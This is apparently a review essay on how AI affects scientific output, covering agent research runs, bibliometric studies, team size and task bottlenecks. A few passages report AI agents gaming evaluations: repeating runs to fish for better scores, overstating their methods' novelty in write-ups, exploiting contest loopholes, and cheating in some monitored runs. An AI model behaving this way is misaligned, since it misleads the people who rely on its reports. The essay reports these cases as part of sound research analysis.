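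For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was the highest-scoring of roughly 150. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a direct comparison. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also overstates how good the best method is. If all 150 methods were equally good, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise above its true value. For this reason, the test on an unseen benchmark is more convincing.

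The result is better evidence for the value of tests that need little compute than for the quality of the agents' ideas. Training 150 methods takes only about 75 GPU-hours. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents cost at most $960 over 48 hours. At the study's rate of $150 an hour, that would pay a human researcher for 6.4 hours.

Other companies' searches and Anthropic's later ones have used far more compute. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Anthropic gave its models up to 12,500 H100 hours in one 48-hour session, equivalent to 260 chips running continuously. A binder is a small protein that attaches to a target, as many drugs do, and designing one from scratch has usually taken months. The models chose where on the target to bind, ran existing design software and screened the candidates. Laboratory tests confirmed that some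 of the designs worked.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists use to edit genes. The search took about 20,000 agent-hours, equal to roughly ten years of full-time work for one person if an agent does as much in an hour as a person does. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes did.

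The discovery may have depended on human work that the figures don't count. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them.

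Two groups searching the same public databases can easily find the same thing independently, so the overlap alone doesn't show that information leaked. Mestre's point about guidance matters more for how output scales. If Anthropic's biologists told the agents where to look, 9,500 agents would find ten times as much only if somebody could suggest ten times as many good places to look.

The mathematical results of late 2026 are harder to attribute to hidden guidance, and much more valuable. On October 18, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A day later, they had a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) includes it. The proof also settles two other central conjectures, including the Kakeya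 conjecture, which human mathematicians had proved in three dimensions just the year before. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November.

On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page solution to the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of the space into itself. The answer is no. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) that an internal model found the counterexample, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer checks.

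These proofs show that AI models can produce new ideas of the highest quality, at least where a computer can check the answer. They don't yet show how the number of such results depends on compute. To work that out, we would need to know how much compute the models used on each problem, including all the ones they failed to solve. It would also help to know whether the models would have solved twice as many problems with twice the compute, or only solved the same ones sooner.

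### Open-ended research

Agents have done much worse when asked to invent a new method or answer a broad research question. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to come up with a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper. The human technique, SDPO, lets a language model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The first two models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, had not seen the paper. Each received 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to improve on.

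GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Even this small gain seems to have come from methods that Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique failed to improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In their write-ups, both models overstated how new and useful their methods were.

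Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap in Prime Intellect's speedrun with about 1,700 GPU-hours, little more than half of what Epoch AI gave it. An agent in the speedrun can collect many small improvements, and Prime Intellect notes that all the winning ingredients resembled published methods. In Epoch AI's task, a model needed one idea that it had not read about to match SDPO. Agents seem to turn compute into new combinations of known techniques much more reliably than into new techniques.

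The agents' problems went beyond finding ideas. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, showed signs of having memorised the SDPO paper but still failed to match its result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several bad experiments.

The comparison is also slightly biased against the models. Epoch AI chose SDPO because it had worked, and most human teams with 3,000 GPU-hours would presumably not have invented it either. A single task is weak evidence about other kinds of research. Owen and Bye think models from a year earlier would have scored far worse.

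A second test covered whole research projects. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents running on Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the AI model and a further budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agents' results as they would a conference submission.

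The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas much like those of the human authors, then tested them on small, artificial datasets. They accepted the negative results without question and abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours.

More compute would probably not have helped, because both agents finished with over half of their $3,000 unspent even though they had been encouraged to use it all. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times without getting an acceptance. These reviewers spotted many of the flaws that human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text instead of designing better experiments. The search loop therefore failed at the step where the model must turn a bad score into a better proposal.

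The original authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The study consists of only two case studies, although Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a commentary on the study from AI as Normal Technology, calls open-ended work an unresolved bottleneck but leaves open whether AI progress depends on removing it.

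### The human labour behind the results

Figures such as 950 agents or 20,000 GPU-hours leave out the people who made the runs possible. Some of their labour only has to be done once. Thousands of people trained the AI models and wrote the software that the agents use, but a company doesn't need more of them to run its agents a thousand more times. Instructions can also be reused. Anthropic supplied a prompt of roughly 16,000 words for the protein designs, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*. This labour makes a result less autonomous than it sounds, but it doesn't stop output from growing with compute.

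Other work has to be repeated for each new problem. Somebody has to choose the problem and find a way to score the answers. Chen and colleagues picked ten behaviours that already had public benchmarks and validated three to five benchmarks for each. They found that agents that optimised for a single benchmark produced methods that did not work elsewhere. In one run, Kosmos reproduced an unpublished finding about how cooling protects the brain, using measurements from mice that human scientists had already bred, treated and analysed. A thousand more runs on that dataset would soon leave nothing new to find in it.

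AI can take over some of this preparation. Liu and colleagues originally gave ASI-Arch a library of research insights that people had selected. When they had GPT-5.5 compile the library instead, the search did about equally well. Chen and colleagues also found that agents did no better starting from a human researcher's idea than choosing their own direction.

Checking results is harder to hand over to agents. Owen and Bye had to examine every claim the models made, which they say undercuts the value of using AI for research. In METR's speedrun, only about 70% of the improvements the best models found met the maintainer's standards for inclusion in the contest's shared code. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar contest in image recognition, in which the best-performing model was also the best at exploiting loopholes in the rules.

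The time spent checking results limits how much each scientist can gain from more compute. Users estimate that a Kosmos run does about six months of research, or roughly 1,070 working hours. If a scientist needs a 40-hour week to prepare each run and check its results, Kosmos can multiply that scientist's output by at most about 27. More chips can't raise this limit, but a more accurate system could, because its users would have less to check.

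AI systems can also check each other. Chen and colleagues had one AI model read the agents' code before each experiment. They monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4% that involved cheating. Such checks work when the rules are clear. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI safety research includes many tasks with no clear standard of success, where automated work could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Expert review remains the safest option for such work, but it is slow. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each review took an expert days.

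## Do scientists who use AI publish more, and do research teams change size?

Most scientists who use AI use it in projects they lead. Their papers list every author, so we can use a large database of papers to measure how much each scientist publishes and how big teams are. If AI is making scientific output depend less on the number of researchers, we would expect more papers per scientist, smaller teams, or both.

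In *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) made one of the largest comparisons of scientists who use AI with those who don't. The version published in *Nature* in 2026 covers 41.3 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year and received 4.84 times as many citations, but AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics. To measure this range, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together. They then took equal-sized samples of AI papers and other papers and measured how far each sample spread from its centre.

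A second large study, by Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), focused on language models and used 2.1 million preprints. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study found output rose by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on the field and the author's background. The increase was largest in the social sciences and humanities and among non-native English speakers.

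### How to tell who uses AI

Hao and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to recognise AI papers from their titles and abstracts. The training data were papers from AI journals and conferences and a random sample of other papers. Experts then labelled 1,200 papers by hand. BERT scored 0.876 against their labels, where 1 would mean that it missed no AI papers and wrongly flagged no others.

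This method finds research that uses AI as a method, such as a study that predicts diabetes with a neural network. It would miss a chemist who used ChatGPT to polish a paper about an ordinary experiment. In the first version of the study, only 1.57% of papers counted as AI-assisted. Only about 12% of the 41.3 million papers date from the generative AI period, which began with ChatGPT.

Everyday use of language models is harder to detect. Castellacci and colleagues cite a finding that only 1.5% of medical manuscripts disclose it. Authors have a reason not to disclose it, because readers rate a manuscript 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale when they learn that AI helped. Researchers usually look for telltale features in the text instead. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, tried two detection algorithms and abandoned them, partly because the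 algorithms flagged papers older than the language models. Text analysis also can't show whether AI helped with code or ideas.

Detecting AI use through papers can make a scientist's output appear to rise when it hasn't. Suppose a scientist posts one preprint a year on average, at random times, and AI makes no difference. An analyst assumes the scientist adopted AI on the day of the first preprint that shows signs of it. The year starting on that day contains this preprint and, on average, one more, so output appears to double. To avoid this, the analyst has to leave the first preprint out of the count.

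People may well also start using a language model just when they have results to write up, in which case they might have published more without it. Studies of universities that buy supercomputers can have a similar timing problem. The gains are larger among non-native speakers, which is some reassurance that timing doesn't explain the whole increase, because a language model saves them more work and a coincidence of timing would not favour them.

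The same pattern suggests that much of the gain comes from faster writing, which is limited by how much time scientists spend writing. If AI only saved writing time, it would have to free 19% of a scientist's working hours to raise output by 23.7%, and 47% to raise it by 89.3%. Few scientists spend nearly half their time writing, so those with the largest gains probably also used AI for other work or posted papers they would otherwise have left unfinished.

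### How much of the gap AI explains

In the first version of their study, Hao and colleagues reported that AI users published 1.67 times as many papers as non-users. The ratio rose to 3.02 in the published version, probably because the sample shrank from 67.9 million papers to 41.3 million. Both figures are simple averages, so they depend heavily on how many occasional authors are in each group. When Hao and colleagues kept only researchers who had published for at least five years in a row, the ratio fell from 3.02 to 2.40. The rise from 1.67 to 3.02 is therefore not evidence that AI became more useful between the two versions.

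| Comparison | Papers per year by AI users, relative to others |
|---|---|
| First version, 67.9 million papers | 1.67 times |
| Published version, 41.3 million papers | 3.02 times |
| Researchers publishing at least five years in a row | 2.40 times |
| Researchers publishing at least ten years in a row | 2.41 times |
| Scientists with similar output in their first three years, compared in year ten | 1.10 times |

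The bottom row comes from a check on whether productive scientists were more likely to adopt AI. Hao and colleagues compared scientists who first used AI in the third year of their careers with others who had been equally productive until then but never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users were publishing 9.61% more papers a year. In a similar comparison of scientists matched on early citations, the AI users had 24.45% more citations. Hao and colleagues take the remaining advantage as a sign that AI itself helps. But the gap in papers fell from 202% to less than 10% in the matched comparison, so most of the original gap probably reflects which scientists adopt AI.

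Part of the raw gap may come from how the groups are defined. In their career analysis, Hao and colleagues count people as AI scientists if they have published AI-assisted papers, and people who write more papers have more chances to do so. Suppose that half of all scientists write 2 papers in their careers and half write 20, that AI has no effect on output, and that each paper has a 1.57% chance of using AI. Scientists with at least one AI paper would average about 18 papers and the rest about 10, a ratio of nearly 1.9.

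Matching on early output reduces this problem but does not remove it. The comparison group contains only scientists who never went on to use AI, and scientists whose output dropped after the third year had fewer chances to start using it. The 9.61% could therefore still be too high.

The estimate could also be far too low for today's AI. A scientist who started using AI in year three and had reached year ten by the end of the data must have started using it by about 2018, so the estimate doesn't measure the effect of language models.

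AI users may also have more money. *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (2026) examines 58,746 projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health. The average award was $675,129 for projects involving AI, 13.4% more than the $595,135 average for the others. If output rises in proportion to funding, a difference of that size could account for the whole 9.61%. Hao and colleagues found almost no correlation between how common AI is in a topic and how readily its AI papers win funding, but AI users within a topic could still have larger grants than their colleagues.

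Scientists who take up AI may also stop doing other kinds of work. Hao and colleagues found that AI is more common in topics with plenty of data, and that this link has strengthened with each generation of AI. A biologist who gives up animal experiments to analyse existing datasets may publish more because each paper takes less time. The extra papers then replace experiments that nobody is doing any more, and the biologist may be no faster at either kind of work.

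Some of the gain may also come from displacing other scientists' papers. For example, two equal groups might each publish 100 papers a year in journals with room for 200 in total. If one group adopts AI and gets 120 papers accepted, only 80 places remain for the other. The adopters then publish 1.5 times as many papers as the others, but total output hasn't changed. Preprint servers have no such limit, so this matters less for Kusumegi and colleagues' result. Castellacci and colleagues conclude that the evidence is good for gains to individuals but lacking for faster progress in science as a whole.

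### Papers per scientist and authors per paper

Even a real rise in papers per scientist need not mean more papers in total, because databases credit a paper to every one of its authors:

total papers = number of scientists × papers per scientist / authors per paper

Suppose 1,000 scientists each appear on 4 papers a year and each paper has 5 authors. They publish 800 papers in total. If each scientist then appears on 6 papers a year, the total rises to 1,200 if teams stay the same size. If teams grow to 7.5 authors, the total is still 800, and each scientist appears on more papers only because each paper has more authors. If teams shrink to 4, the total rises to 1,500.

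In Hao and colleagues' data, AI papers have on average 1.33 fewer authors than other papers, a difference of 19%. The first version of their paper put the difference at 1.5 authors and broke it down by seniority. AI papers had 36% fewer junior scientists, meaning people who had never led a team, but only 16% fewer established ones. We would expect this pattern if AI did the work of research assistants, but also if AI had no effect on teams, because a paper based on computer analysis needs fewer people than a clinical trial or a series of laboratory experiments.

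Smaller teams may partly explain why the study also found that junior scientists who use AI are 32% more likely to become team leaders. Hao and colleagues count a paper's last author as its leader. With an average of 4.95 authors instead of 6.45, any given author would be 30% more likely to be listed last if the order were random. Author order isn't random, so team size can't be the whole explanation, but the finding is weaker evidence that AI speeds up careers than it first appears.

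### Conflicting evidence on team size

Hosseinioun, Uzzi and Fosse (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, found the opposite in grant proposals. They studied funded and rejected applications to a large international funding agency, using keywords and a language model to identify whether each project planned to use AI and for what. They then compared budgets, teams and later publications. Projects that planned to use AI had larger teams, devoted more of their resources to people and took on a wider range of tasks. Their scientific results were only modestly better, and the improvement was concentrated among the most successful projects.

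The larger share of resources going to people suggests that AI complements researchers in these projects rather than replacing them, at least in the short run. But proposals show only what applicants plan to spend, and a laboratory that pays $20 a month for a chatbot may not list it. The increase may also reflect applicants with ambitious plans asking for both AI and more staff.

Both findings can be true, because one project can produce several papers that each list only part of the team. A team of eight might produce one paper with eight authors, or use AI to produce three papers with four authors each. In the second case, the team would look smaller in a database of papers, although the project employs just as many people.

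Other studies look for changes since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. *This Time Is Different* (2026) reports that teams using generative AI are smaller than teams using older kinds of AI. It identifies papers by technical terms in the title or abstract, so it would count a paper on what doctors think of ChatGPT as well as one that used ChatGPT as a tool. About three-quarters of its generative AI papers concern the underlying algorithms. It compares generative AI papers with older kinds of AI papers, so it doesn't show how team size in either group differs from research without AI.

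Bianchini and Coroama compared 117,211 *PLOS ONE* papers from before and after ChatGPT's release, so they didn't need to detect which papers used AI. The journal requires authors to state who did what. The average paper had 6.62 authors in 2018–2019 and 6.23 in 2024–2025. They don't attribute this 6% drop directly to language models. Teams that had published together before grew from 4.19 to 4.85 members, while newly formed teams shrank from 6.90 to 6.43.

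Their main finding is that fewer team members now take part in each task than suggested by earlier trends, especially in developing ideas, carrying out the research and writing. They expected larger effects on coding and writing than on tasks such as raising funds. But in the raw averages, the number of people involved in writing, and in data work and coding, fell by only 2%, less than the drop in team size, while the number involved in funding and resources fell by 12%.

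Unlike the main analysis, these raw figures don't adjust for changes in the mix of fields and authors. Still, they show how much the result depends on extending a trend from 2018–2021, years that include the pandemic. ChatGPT also reached every team at once, so there is no unaffected group to compare with.

In *AI and the Research Team*, Fourie (2026) uses laboratories that do more physical work as a rough comparison group, since AI should affect computational research sooner. Fourie scored 2,279 laboratory leaders by how physical their earlier research had been, then tracked their 36,186 preprints month by month. If AI at first lets laboratories take on more work, the number of authors should have grown faster on computational papers. Fourie found no detectable difference through 2025. The estimate was 0.19 in the opposite direction, with a standard error of 0.26, so the study could have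 missed a moderate effect either way.

The number of papers per laboratory leader didn't respond either. This is hard to reconcile with a large general gain in output from AI, unless the gain was about equal in computational and physical research. Fourie attributes the lack of response to AI not having spread widely enough yet. In a survey of quantitative social scientists in early 2026, 20% regularly used coding agents, and use had surged only in late December 2025. If Fourie's explanation is right, author counts could not have responded before the second half of 2026.

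| Source | Comparison | Difference in team size |
|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | AI papers and other papers | 19% fewer authors |
| *This Time Is Different* | Papers on generative AI and on older AI | Fewer authors |
| Bianchini and Coroama | One journal, 2024–2025 and 2018–2019 | 6% fewer authors |
| Hosseinioun and colleagues | Grant proposals with and without AI | Larger teams |
| Fourie | Computational and physical research, through 2025 | None detected |

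None of these studies isolates the effect of AI on team size. Together they are consistent with a small decrease in authors per paper, but they don't show that laboratories employ fewer people.

### Why teams might grow before they shrink

Fourie also offers a model in which AI has opposite effects on team size at different stages. A laboratory has one leader with limited attention and other members who carry out the work. AI takes over a growing share of that work at a lower price. Cheaper work lets the laboratory do more, which creates jobs, but automation also leaves less of each project for people to do.

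If AI does a share s of the work, and an AI task costs r times as much as the same task done by a person, then the average cost of work is

c = 1 − (1 − r) · s

compared with 1 before AI. The laboratory expands its total work in proportion to c^(−1/(1−β)), where β is the output elasticity of that work for a given leader. People do the remaining share, 1 − s. With Fourie's benchmark values of β = 0.6 and r = 0.1, a laboratory whose work AI could eventually do in full would develop as follows.

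| Share of the work done by AI | Members employed, excluding the leader | Laboratory output | Output per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 6.4 | 12 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 2.5 | 28 | 11 |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 31 | 100 |

The team is largest when AI does about 93% of the work. If people must always do more than about 7% of it, for example because they have to handle samples, the team never shrinks.

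The sixfold growth in staff is unrealistic for science as a whole because Fourie holds salaries fixed. If every laboratory tried to hire six times as many people, salaries would rise long before the laboratories succeeded. The model is more useful for explaining why teams that grow at first could still shrink later.

Fourie uses METR's time horizons to estimate when the decline could begin. In fields where AI can do all the work except the leader's, team size would peak in early 2027 if scientists adopted new AI systems immediately, or around mid-2028 if adoption were delayed. The forecast applies most directly to algebra and number theory and to theoretical computer science. It depends on nearly complete adoption. If 80% to 100% of the work that AI could do eventually goes to AI, team size peaks in only about half of the simulations.

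In *AI is to academic research what the tractor was to farming*, Lemire (2026) expects research teams to shrink without growing first. Lemire, a software performance expert who draws on a talk by Thore Husfeldt, says that a professor usually writes a plan, wins funding for about five years and spends most of it on graduate students who carry out the plan. If the plan is good, Lemire argues, the professor can now give it to an AI system as a prompt. Lemire therefore expects more scientists to work alone, and access to the best AI to matter more than money for students.

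The argument is most convincing in mathematics. Fourie cites a formal proof that an AI system produced in January 2026 for a problem posed by Paul Erdős, and a public list of dozens more Erdős problems that AI has solved. A mathematician with a good problem may no longer need a collaborator to work out the details. But much of what graduate students do in a biology laboratory is physical. Lemire expects AI to take over more experiments, but offers no data on how soon. Universities also employ graduate students to train them, so they may keep funding students whose help a professor no longer needs.

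Lemire doubts that authorship will reveal the change, because the research paper is losing its meaning, but expects important discoveries to be easier to trace to one person using AI. Lemire also says the total number of researchers may grow if demand for research does. If a thousand scientists left their teams of five and each ran a project alone, they would run five times as many projects, but the number of projects would still depend on the number of scientists because each project would need one.

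### What higher output per scientist can show

Even if AI caused the entire threefold gap in Hao and colleagues' study, the output of AI-assisted research could still scale with the number of researchers, because an extra scientist with the same tools would add as much as any other.

The research workforce has grown by 4.4% a year. A one-time rise of 9.61% in every scientist's output would equal about two years of that growth. The gains in Kusumegi and colleagues' range would equal 5 to 15 years, and a threefold gain would equal about 26.

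Fourie's model shows why a moderate gain in output per team member is ambiguous. As AI's share of the work rises from nothing to 90%, output per member nearly doubles and the team grows more than sixfold, so most of the growth in output comes with additional people. The team shrinks while output keeps rising only at a later stage, when output per member is many times its original level. The gains that bibliometric studies report, from 10% to threefold, are mostly typical of the earlier stage.

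In this model, the number of leaders still matters even if AI does all the members' work. Doubling the AI work available to each leader multiplies output by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. Doubling the number of leaders, with the same amount of AI work per leader, doubles output. Output would then depend on both compute and people, but people would be needed only to lead.

Bibliometric studies can't measure either of these effects, because they record whether scientists used AI but not how much compute they used. A small neural network on a laptop counts the same as a model that ran on a thousand chips. Every observation also includes at least one human author, so the data don't show what happens to output when compute grows and the number of scientists stays fixed.

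## Which research tasks AI speeds up and which hold output back

Whether extra compute raises scientific output depends partly on which research tasks AI speeds up, because it speeds up some far more than others. Suppose a project takes twelve months, with six spent in the laboratory and six on reading, planning, analysis and writing. If AI makes the non-laboratory work twice as fast, the project takes nine months. If AI makes that work ten times as fast, the project takes 6.6 months. Even if that work became instant, the project would take six months, and more spending on AI could not shorten it further unless the laboratory work also sped up.

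Computer engineers know this rule as Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / (p + (1 − p)/s)

Here p is the share of the time that AI cannot shorten, and s is how many times faster the rest becomes. As s grows, the overall speed-up approaches 1/p. The limit is therefore 2 when p is one-half, 10 when p is one-tenth, and about 1.1 when p is nine-tenths. This is the simplest case of the task-based models described earlier, with no substitution between tasks (σ = 0).

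Finishing each project faster does not always increase output. If the people who used to analyse data can move into the laboratory, the team in the example finishes twice as many projects a year. But if everyone is waiting for one microscope that already runs day and night, each project finishes sooner but the team completes the same number a year.

### Faster ideas and better ideas

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, a chapter for the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), divide research into four stages: finding a question, generating ideas, turning an idea into a design, and testing it. Their knowledge production function has Romer's form:

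dA/dt = ω · A · S, where ω = α · β · γ · δ

S is the number of scientists, and the four Greek letters on the right measure how productive scientists are at each stage. Because the terms are multiplied, low productivity at any one stage lowers the total. According to the chapter, experiments and clinical trials are likely bottlenecks and could keep overall gains small for a long time, even if AI transforms the other stages.

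In the project example the times of the stages add up, whereas here their productivities multiply, so doubling the productivity of any stage doubles output, with no ceiling. Both can be right, because AI can propose either more candidates or better ones. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 molecules a year and one of them works. An AI system that proposes ten times as many equally good molecules doesn't raise output, since the laboratory can still test only 100. A system that proposes better molecules, so that five in 100 work, raises output fivefold with no extra laboratory work. AlphaFold is the chapter's example of a strong design aid.

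Agrawal and colleagues assume in their model that human judgement will remain necessary in at least some stages for about the next ten years, particularly where data are sparse. Recent proofs in mathematics make that assumption look less safe than it did when the chapter appeared in March 2026. They also cite a calculation by the economist Chad Jones that automating all cognitive work, which makes up roughly a third of GDP, would raise GDP by only 50% even if the automation were unlimited. The calculation is the same as in the project example, with p equal to two-thirds.

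### What scientists use AI for

Three AI companies published studies in autumn 2026 of how scientists use their products.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, used classifiers to pick out the scientific interactions among 15 million with Google's Gemini models. The study also catalogued more than 2,600 specialised AI models and surveyed over 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week and putting most of that time back into research. Someone who can do 40 hours' work in 33 can do about 21% more in a full week, provided the extra time is as productive as the rest.

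The survey also suggests that the extra work is held up at later stages of research. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage in the past two years, and that 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Among those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking the AI's output.

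If AI speeds up ideas but not experiments, we would expect a backlog of untested hypotheses, but the backlog doesn't show how much knowledge testing them would produce. Leaving poor hypotheses untested doesn't hold science back. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Mihai Codreanu says the study did not look at the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering. About half of the respondents said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work.

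Gemini use in science is higher in countries with more scientists, as we would expect if AI mainly assists them. If AI agents did most research, use could also be high in countries with few scientists, as long as somebody paid for it.

OpenAI's study has a smaller but better-defined sample. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists in a programme that gives researchers free access to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the task required more expertise.

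OpenAI also surveyed 251 of the participants. They estimated that they worked about 1.9 times as fast with AI at the same quality, and that coding would take almost three times as long without it, according to *科学家拿AI干什么？* (智东西, 2026), a Chinese press report on the study. About 45% said that checking and correcting answers limited AI's value (许, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, 2026). In the same article, Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts the productivity figures because people, especially AI enthusiasts, judge their own productivity badly.

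Nearly all respondents to OpenAI's survey expected AI to speed up discovery. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), OpenAI asked them to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI. About half expected it three to six years sooner, which would make discovery 1.4 to 2.5 times as fast. These are forecasts by people who had signed up for the product, not measurements.

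Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions with Claude and the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic compared the share of sessions spent on each kind of task with an estimate of how researchers divide their research time.

| Task | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
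| Analysing data | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Generating ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Relative to the time they spend on each task, scientists used Claude least for generating ideas and gathering data, which a survey of 528 scientists ranked first and second in importance to results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) lists Anthropic's explanations: gathering data often involves physical work, some scientists prefer to develop ideas themselves, and people may also work out ideas in sessions that count as something else. OpenAI found that 68% of its scientists had used ChatGPT to explore or refine ideas. The two results don't conflict, because OpenAI counted anyone who had sent at least three such messages.

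Anthropic's study used an AI model to sort the research sessions, and the model made many mistakes at the finest level of classification. In a test on 5,000 artificial transcripts, it identified the right field 83% of the time and the right task 69% of the time, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026). The broad categories in the table should be more reliable, since many wrong guesses would still fall in the right broad category.

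### Estimates from sellers and a randomised trial

The three estimates of time saved are similar when converted to hours per week. In the task database behind Anthropic's study, teaching, reviewing and other non-research duties take up 63.4% of a researcher's time, which leaves 14.6 hours of research in a 40-hour week. OpenAI's 1.9-fold speed-up would save 6.9 of those hours, almost exactly what Google's respondents reported. Anthropic estimates that today's AI could take over a median of 38% of research hours across fields, or about 5.6 hours a week.

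This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all sell the tools they studied, and each has records only of its own users. Google recruited its survey sample through online panels, where frequent AI users may be overrepresented, and most of Anthropic's respondents were active AI users in the life and health sciences. Google's and OpenAI's figures for time saved are the scientists' own estimates, while Anthropic's figure combines survey answers with an AI model's ratings of which tasks AI can do. Findings that make the tools look less useful, such as growing backlogs and time spent checking, are probably more trustworthy.

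In March 2026, Anthropic recruited quantitative social scientists who did not yet use coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two free months of Claude Code, which it sells. *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that after six months this group had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. By contrast, researchers who had chosen to adopt coding agents did produce more than non-adopters, much as in the publication records discussed above.

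If AI sped up the early steps but the later ones held the work back, that would explain why there were more projects without more papers. Another possible explanation is that the papers weren't ready yet, because a social science project often takes longer than six months. The free access also changed behaviour only moderately. In the treated group, 42% used AI for data analysis, against 35% of the control group, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect on papers.

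### How Anthropic gets from 2 to 16 times the output

Anthropic's study also contains three scenarios for how much more research the same budget could buy. *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, explains the calculation.

To estimate how much research work AI can do, Anthropic ranked 7,262 research tasks using an AI model's judgments of which task in a pair AI could do better. It then assigned each task one of five levels of AI involvement, from none to full automation, and counted AI as doing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the task's human hours. By this estimate, today's AI can do the work of 27% to 52% of research hours, depending on the field.

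The second step is cost. Anthropic assumes that a researcher costs $95 an hour and an AI agent $30, and that the agent needs 0.2 hours for work that takes a person one hour. AI therefore does $95 worth of work for $6. If AI does a share a of the hours and the mix of tasks stays fixed, the cost of a project falls from 1 to

c = (1 − a) + a · 6/95

and the same budget buys 1/c times as many projects. At a = 27% this gives 1.34, and at 52% it gives 1.95. Anthropic's own results for today's AI run from 1.35 in the arts to 2.02 in statistics, so this simple formula comes close.

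| Scenario | Computer science | Statistics | Chemistry and similar laboratory fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's AI, adopted everywhere | 1.96 times | 2.02 times | 1.41 times (chemistry) |
| AI does 75% of non-physical work | Nearly 8 times | About 7 times | 2 to 3 times |
| AI does all non-physical work | 15 to 16 times | 15 to 16 times | 3 to 4 times |

The low and high scenarios differ mostly in how much of the last part of the work AI automates. In the simple formula, output less than doubles when AI does half the work. It rises to 6.4 times its original level when AI does 90%, 13.8 times at 99%, and 95/6, or about 16, times at 100%. A small amount of remaining human work costs little today but would take up most of the budget once everything else was nearly free.

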